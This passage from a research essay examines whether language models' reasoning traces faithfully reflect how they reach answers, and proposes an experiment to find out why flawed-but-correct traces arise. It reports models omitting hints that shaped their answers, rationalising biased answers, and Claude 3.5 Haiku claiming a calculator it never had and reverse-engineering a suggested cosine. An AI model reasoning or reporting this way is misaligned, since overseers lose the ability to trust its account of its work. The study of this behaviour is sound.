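Young cites a finding that, on logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This bears directly on flawed positives. A helpful hint is a bit like a remembered answer because it leads to the right result without a derivation, and readers have the least reason to suspect the trace when the result is right.

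Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace that leaves out a hint is incomplete, but not necessarily unfaithful. They took traces that had failed the hint test from three small models and replaced each trace with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one, so the models had been using some of those traces. They also found that a hint can influence the answer partly through a trace that never mentions it.

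Over 16 attempts at the same question with the professor hint, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped when hints were hidden in the formatting of the prompt. A user normally reads only one trace, and an acknowledgement in another sample doesn't make that trace more informative.

Written reasoning can produce a model's answer even when its steps are invalid. For example, a hint might lead a model to write a bad argument and follow it to the hinted answer, without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes to investigate this by regenerating the rest of the trace from different points, which shows where the hint pushes the reasoning off course and whether it does so in one illogical jump or through a slight bias that builds up.

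Training for reasoning doesn't seem to have created the problem. Hu and colleagues conclude from several studies, including *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), that reasoning models are more faithful than ordinary ones, though far from perfect. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using naturally worded prompts without planted hints. Reasoning models still justified biased answers without disclosing the bias, and sometimes used plainly illogical shortcuts, but they generally did better than other models.

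The effect of further reinforcement learning is less consistent. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) finds that standard training can raise the reward while the model still under-reports its use of shortcuts. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), RLVR made a model's behaviour easier for a reader to follow from its traces with some training data but not with others. The improvement wasn't linked to a stronger dependence on the trace.

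### An invented cosine

All these tests infer what a model did from its text. Interpretability researchers instead look inside the network. They have traced three calculations by Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model that is older than o3 and was not trained as a reasoning model. They mapped how its internal features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) influenced one another and the output. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the map showed that it computed the square root of 64, which matched what it wrote.

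The other two calculations needed the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute directly. In one, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the map showed no sign of calculation. In the other, the prompt included a claim that someone had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The true value is about 0.76, or 0.92 if the number is in degrees.

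The researchers then suppressed the features for "4", "5" and division by 5, and the output moved away from 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to fit it. This is strong evidence that the false cosine came from the hint. The evidence for the made-up calculator is weaker, since the method can miss parts of a computation and the model may have been making an educated guess. The researchers also chose examples where their method worked well, so the maps can't show how often models make up steps like these. Nor can the maps show which stage of training produced this behavior.

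Simpler methods suggest that early decisions are common. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, conclude from probes and direct changes to activations that instruction-tuned models often determine their answer before writing a trace. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes to predict, before the first word of the trace, whether a model would rationalise a hinted answer. A successful prediction doesn't by itself mean the trace is redundant. A model may lean towards an answer at the start and still need the trace to reach it, and on an easy question its answer is predictable even if it works everything out in writing.

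### Used and wrong, valid and unused

A reasoning trace can be valid even when the model doesn't use it to reach the answer. For example, a model might give the answer a probability of 0.9 before writing anything, then recite a memorised proof that has no effect on the answer. A marker would find no mistakes in the proof.

A trace can also affect the answer for some reason other than its content. Valmeekam and colleagues trained networks on traces swapped between mazes. If they had cut short the traces these networks produced, the answers might well have changed, even though the steps described the wrong maze.

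Yu and colleagues' example of clearer reasoning after training on MATH shows the opposite problem. The question asks for the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ −|x| + 3, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. The trained model describes the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which has a base of 6, a height of 1.5 and, by coincidence, an area of 4.5. The trace is a flawed positive because it reaches the correct answer through invalid reasoning. It is still longer and more concrete than the trace from before training, and a second model could probably follow it to 4.5 with or without the question.

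Rewarding the two measures directly doesn't prevent false steps either. Yu and colleagues print a trace in which a model trained with an added reward has to count the ones in the binary form of 102,202,527. The model writes out the wrong binary number and reports that it contains 16 ones. That number contains 8, and the correct count is 17. Since 16 is much closer to 17 than to 8, the model may have estimated the total without counting the digits it wrote.

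## How to design an experiment that separates the causes

The experiments so far each vary one or two of the candidate causes. Palandye and colleagues varied the reward but used only one set of problems. Valmeekam and colleagues varied the traces their maze networks learned from, but then gave them all the same outcome reward. An experiment that varies both the reward and the data could show how much each contributes and whether the effect of one depends on the other.

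### Defining the error

Researchers should decide what counts as an error before they train anything. For flawed positives, a good starting point is the definition used in *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) for 3,400 solutions with expert-marked errors. It covers wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. Researchers should count missing justifications separately, so that they don't mistake fuller solutions for sounder ones.

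Zheng and colleagues marked only the earliest error in each solution, because it is debatable whether a valid deduction from a false result is correct. Jia and colleagues avoid this question by labelling the trace from the start up to a given point, rather than the single step. Once an error appears, the trace counts as wrong at every later point too.

That rule is too strict for reasoning models, which often try an idea and then drop it. A response shouldn't count as a flawed positive just because it contains a false step that the model later withdraws and that the answer doesn't depend on.

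### Four versions of training

Every run starts from the same checkpoint, with the same number of updates and the same limit on length. Only the reward differs:

- Outcome reward: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- Outcome plus process reward: the same, except that a right answer with a flawed trace earns less, as in the penalty that Ding and colleagues used.
- Random reward: the outcome rewards, shuffled among the rollouts for each question.
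- No reward: supervised fine-tuning on the checkpoint's own responses to the same problems.

Shuffling rewards within each group keeps the group's mean and standard deviation, so the advantages are as large as with the ordinary outcome reward but don't depend on which responses were right. The experiment needs this version because random rewards alone greatly raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. The version without a reward needs an unfiltered sample of the model's responses, because keeping only those with right answers, as developers usually do, would select by outcome again. Imitating an unfiltered sample of its own text should change a model very little on average.

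The difference between the outcome-reward and random-reward versions measures the effect of basing the reward on whether answers are right. The difference between the random-reward version and the one without a reward measures the effect of the reinforcement learning procedure itself, including GRPO's clipping rule. The difference between the two versions with an outcome reward measures the effect of checking the steps.

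The experiment needs a process reward that locates errors well. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a reward model trained on automatically generated step labels was very poor at this, and the best reward model had a large amount of additional step-by-step supervision. Running a judge during training need not slow it much, since Ding and colleagues' judge added less than 20% to the training time.

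Penalising flawed positives also changes how often a right answer earns the full reward. A control run could penalise the same number of right-answer responses at random. If the flawed share falls only when the judge chooses which responses to penalise, the information about the steps caused the drop.

### Seen and new problems

The second factor is whether the model saw the answers in pretraining. Sorting existing competition problems into seen and unseen isn't ideal, because famous problems are copied more often and may differ in difficulty. Difficulty matters because the same outcome reward can succeed or fail depending on how many easy examples the training data contain, as Ran-Milo and colleagues showed.

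Choosing the seen problems at random is better. Researchers could write a large set of new problems, randomly pick half, and add these with their answers to the text used in the last part of pretraining. Apart from chance, any difference between the model's results on the two halves would then come from exposure to the answers. Adding only the final answers would test whether the model recalls an answer without deriving it. Adding full solutions would let the model memorise valid steps as well, which Wu and colleagues suspect happened with Qwen.

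This requires a model whose pretraining text is public, so that researchers can check that the new problems are absent from it. Qwen2.5's developers released its parameters but not its pretraining text, which is why Wu and colleagues had to infer contamination from truncated questions. The Allen Institute for AI releases the pretraining data, training code and intermediate checkpoints of its OLMo models, so researchers can search the data for a problem and resume pretraining from a chosen checkpoint. A search for exact wording will miss translations and paraphrases, so the truncated-question test is useful as a second check.

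Each reinforcement learning run should use either seen or new problems, and researchers should test the resulting model on held-out problems of the same type. If a run mixed the two, habits the model learned on one type could spread to the other. With four versions of training and two sets of problems, the experiment has eight combinations.

### A second network

The researchers would then repeat all eight with a different architecture, such as one with the same number of parameters in more but narrower layers. Both networks need to learn from the same pretraining text, so that the effect of different data isn't mistaken for the effect of architecture. If limited computation per token causes the invalid steps, the deeper network should make fewer of them, mainly where one line of the trace covers several operations that depend on each other.

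Pretraining a second network takes a lot of compute. A test that takes less keeps the same network and gives it problems with longer chains, without allowing more written steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth can't always find the end of a chain in one step, and their proof also covers any fixed number of intermediate steps. Errors should therefore become common as the chains grow, whichever reward the model was trained with.

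### What each cause predicts

The table gives the expected change in the flawed share from the starting checkpoint, first for seen problems and then for new ones:

| Main cause | Outcome reward | Outcome plus process reward | Random reward | No reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome reward | Up, up | Smaller rise or a fall on both | Level, level | Level, level |
| The outcome reward acting on recalled answers | Up, level | Smaller rise or a fall, level | Level, level | Level, level |
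| The reinforcement learning procedure, whatever it rewards | Up, up | Up, up | Up, up | Level, level |
| Further training of any type | Up, up | Up, up | Up, up | Up, up |
| Habits from earlier training | Level, level | Down, down | Level, level | Level, level |
| Limited computation per token | Level, level | Level, level | Level, level | Level, level |

If the model already recalls answers instead of deriving them, the share of flawed reasoning will be higher on seen problems than on unseen ones before any of these runs.

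The last two rows are the hardest to tell apart because a process reward may fail to remove a habit, and may also work around a limit of the network by training the model to write smaller steps. This is the main reason to test a second network that has more layers and is trained on the same text. A limit on computation should ease in the deeper network, while a habit learned from the text should appear in both.

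The causes can also act together, so a real result probably won't match any single row. In that case, the size of each change is more useful than its direction.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that the experiment gave these flawed shares. All the figures are invented.

| Problems | Start | No reward | Random reward | Outcome reward | Outcome plus process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
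| Seen | 38% | 38% | 39% | 40% | 25% |
| New | 22% | 22% | 21% | 20% | 15% |

Before outcome training, the flawed share is 16 points higher on seen problems. Because the answers included in pretraining were chosen at random, exposure to them explains this gap. Outcome training then raises the share by 2 points on seen problems and lowers it by 2 on new ones, so it mostly preserves existing flaws. The random reward and the extra training make almost no difference.

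Adding the process reward to the outcome reward lowers the share by 15 points on seen problems and by 5 points on new ones. The 10-point difference between these effects, called an interaction, means that the process reward helps more where the model has an answer to recall.

Part of that interaction arises because the seen problems had more flaws to remove. The process reward removed a quarter of the flaws on new problems. If it had also removed a quarter on seen problems, the share there would have fallen by 10 points, to 30%, and the interaction would have been 5 points. The other 5 points are better evidence that the process reward works especially well against recalled answers.

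At most 2 points of the 15-point gap on seen problems arose during outcome training, but without the starting figure, a researcher might attribute the whole gap to the outcome reward.

### Selection on right answers

The flawed share covers only responses with right answers, and training changes which responses those are. In ProcessBench, experts found errors in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to school problems from GSM8K. For progressively harder problems, the figure was 18.8% in MATH, 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH. The share rose with difficulty for every model that wrote the solutions.

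A model that learns to solve harder problems can have a higher flawed share overall even if its share on each problem stays the same, as in the earlier example of an easy and a hard question. A process reward that improved accuracy on hard problems could look harmful for this reason alone.

The remedy is to calculate the share for each problem and average the results with the same weights for every run. Problems that the starting checkpoint never solved have no starting share, so they need a separate table. Keeping only the problems that every run solves would be simpler but would discard the hard ones, where the reward may matter most.

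Selection can also occur within a single problem. For example, 100 responses to one problem might include 20 that are sound and right, 10 that are sound until a slip in the last addition, 10 flawed positives, and 60 that are flawed and wrong. Flawed positives then make up 10 of the 30 right answers, or 33%. If training removes only the slips, they make up 10 of 40, or 25%, although the model uses invalid methods as often as before and flawed positives are still 10% of all responses. Researchers should therefore publish the counts of sound and flawed traces for both right and wrong answers, so that readers can calculate both percentages.

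### Correcting for the judge's errors

An experiment of this size needs a judge model to mark most of the traces. Its sensitivity is the share of flawed responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound responses that it passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

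true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula follows from the fact that the flagged responses include both the flawed ones that the judge catches and the sound ones that it flags by mistake. If the judge flags 30% of responses, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the corrected share is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. With a specificity of 0.85, it is 0.15/0.65, or about 23%. This small drop in specificity matters because most of the responses are sound, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

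To find the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to mark some of the same responses. Suppose they mark 100 sound and 100 flawed responses, and the judge classified 90% of the sound ones and 80% of the flawed ones correctly. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the corrected share of 29% would still be uncertain by about 7 points either way, however many other responses the judge marked. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten responses of each type to decide how to divide the rest between the two types. In this example, marking about 130 sound responses and 70 flawed ones would reduce the uncertainty slightly.

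When two runs are compared, some of this uncertainty cancels if the judge makes errors at the same rates in both. If the rates differ, the comparison can be misleading. Suppose the true share of flawed responses is 28% after outcome training and 25% after process training. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 for both models, but its specificity is 0.9 for the first and 0.85 for the second. It flags about 30% of the first model's responses and 31% of the second's. Correcting both with the first model's error rates gives 28% and 30%, so a 3-point improvement looks like a 2-point deterioration.

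Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two judge models marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to multiple-choice questions. Fiedler measured the judges' quality by

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that can't tell good responses from bad. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. With one shared correction, a comparison that should have favoured one model confidently favoured the other. J is also the denominator of the correction, so a weak judge magnifies any mismatch.

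Two models trained from the same checkpoint should be more alike than Gemma and Qwen, but a process reward trains a model to satisfy a judge, which could easily change how often another judge makes mistakes on its responses. People should therefore mark a sample of responses from every version of training, without knowing which version each came from. The judge used for measurement should also be a different model from the one that supplied the reward.

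### How accurate current judges are

Published scores can help in choosing a judge, but they can't replace this calibration. On ProcessBench, a judge must identify the first wrong step, so it gets no credit for correctly rejecting a solution if it picks the wrong step. The score also covers solutions with wrong answers, which the flawed share excludes.

The same judge can be good on one set of problems and poor on another. Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to measure flawed shares. In their test drawn from ProcessBench, it caught 90.8% of the flawed positives, and 85.1% of the responses it flagged were flawed. If the test includes all 1,700 right-answer solutions in ProcessBench, the judge's specificity was about 93% and its J about 0.84.

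Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested judges on harder material. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, and experts spent over 500 hours marking the steps. When judging whole solutions, Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 67.9%, or a J of only 0.36, while GPT-5 had 89.7%, or a J of 0.79. Most of these problems ask for proofs, so the judges would probably do better on problems with short answers.

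Weak judges failed mainly by accepting almost every step, so they would understate the flawed share on hard problems. All three judge models that Pandit and colleagues examined also caught mistakes more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three writers, than in solutions by the other two writers. If training makes a model's mistakes subtler, the measured flawed share could fall without any improvement in the reasoning.

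The judge did better when it reasoned more. Raising gpt-oss-120B from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting improved its balanced F1 score on individual steps from 61 to 75. This score penalises a judge that is good at only one of the two tasks. A majority vote over many quick judgements by the smaller gpt-oss-20B hardly helped. An experimenter with a fixed budget should therefore probably have the judge read each trace once carefully rather than many times quickly.

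Human marks aren't perfect either. For each ProcessBench solution, Zheng and colleagues added experts until three agreed, up to a limit of five. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because the experts never agreed. On Omni-MATH, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the solutions finally marked correct but only 48% of those finally marked wrong. Discarding disputed solutions probably removes many subtle errors, which would make a judge calibrated on the rest look better than it is.

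### How many responses, problems and runs

Suppose the experiment should be able to distinguish a flawed share of 30% from one of 24%. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of right-answer responses needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.30 · 0.70 + 0.24 · 0.76) / 0.06²

which is about 855. If half the answers are right, the model has to generate twice as many responses. Palandye and colleagues' 45 traces leave an uncertainty of about 14 points either way around a share of 40%.

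Judge errors increase the required sample size further. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 turns true shares of 30% and 24% into observed shares of 31% and 26.8%. This shrinks the gap from 6 points to 4.2 and raises the required sample size to about 1,800, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly.

These figures assume independent responses, but responses to the same problem tend to share the same flaws. With m responses per problem and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number grows by a factor of

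1 + (m − 1)ρ

With eight responses per problem and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.1, so the experiment needs about 2,650 responses instead of 855, spread over about 330 problems. Sampling more responses per problem soon stops helping, because at this correlation the experiment needs at least 257 problems however many responses the model writes to each. A test like AIME, with 30 problems a year, is therefore far too small.

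Testing every version on the same problems recovers some precision, because the versions can be compared problem by problem. Fiedler calculates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing problems at random, with replacement, and keeping both models' responses to each problem together.

Showing that training preserved an error takes more data than showing that it removed one. In the invented example, 855 independent responses in each cell would estimate the interaction at between about 4 and 16 points, clearly above zero. But the change on seen problems during outcome training could be anywhere from about −3 to +7 points. Narrowing that range to 2 points either way would take about 4,600 responses at each of the two checkpoints. Researchers who expect preservation should state in advance the largest change they will count as no change.

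Variation between training runs can exceed the differences between rewards, as in *Why2Speak*, and marking more responses doesn't reduce it. Suppose the flawed share varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With one run per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 4.2 points, even with unlimited responses. Five runs per version reduce the standard error to 1.9 points, which gives about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points.

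Five runs for each of the eight combinations, repeated with the second network, make 80 runs. Wen and colleagues' single run with a 32-billion-parameter model took more than two weeks, so a full experiment is realistic only with much smaller models. A group that can't do all the runs could start with the two outcome-based versions on seen and new problems, which is enough to estimate the interaction. Mazes like those of Valmeekam and colleagues would make a good pilot, because the networks are small and a program can check every step without a judge.
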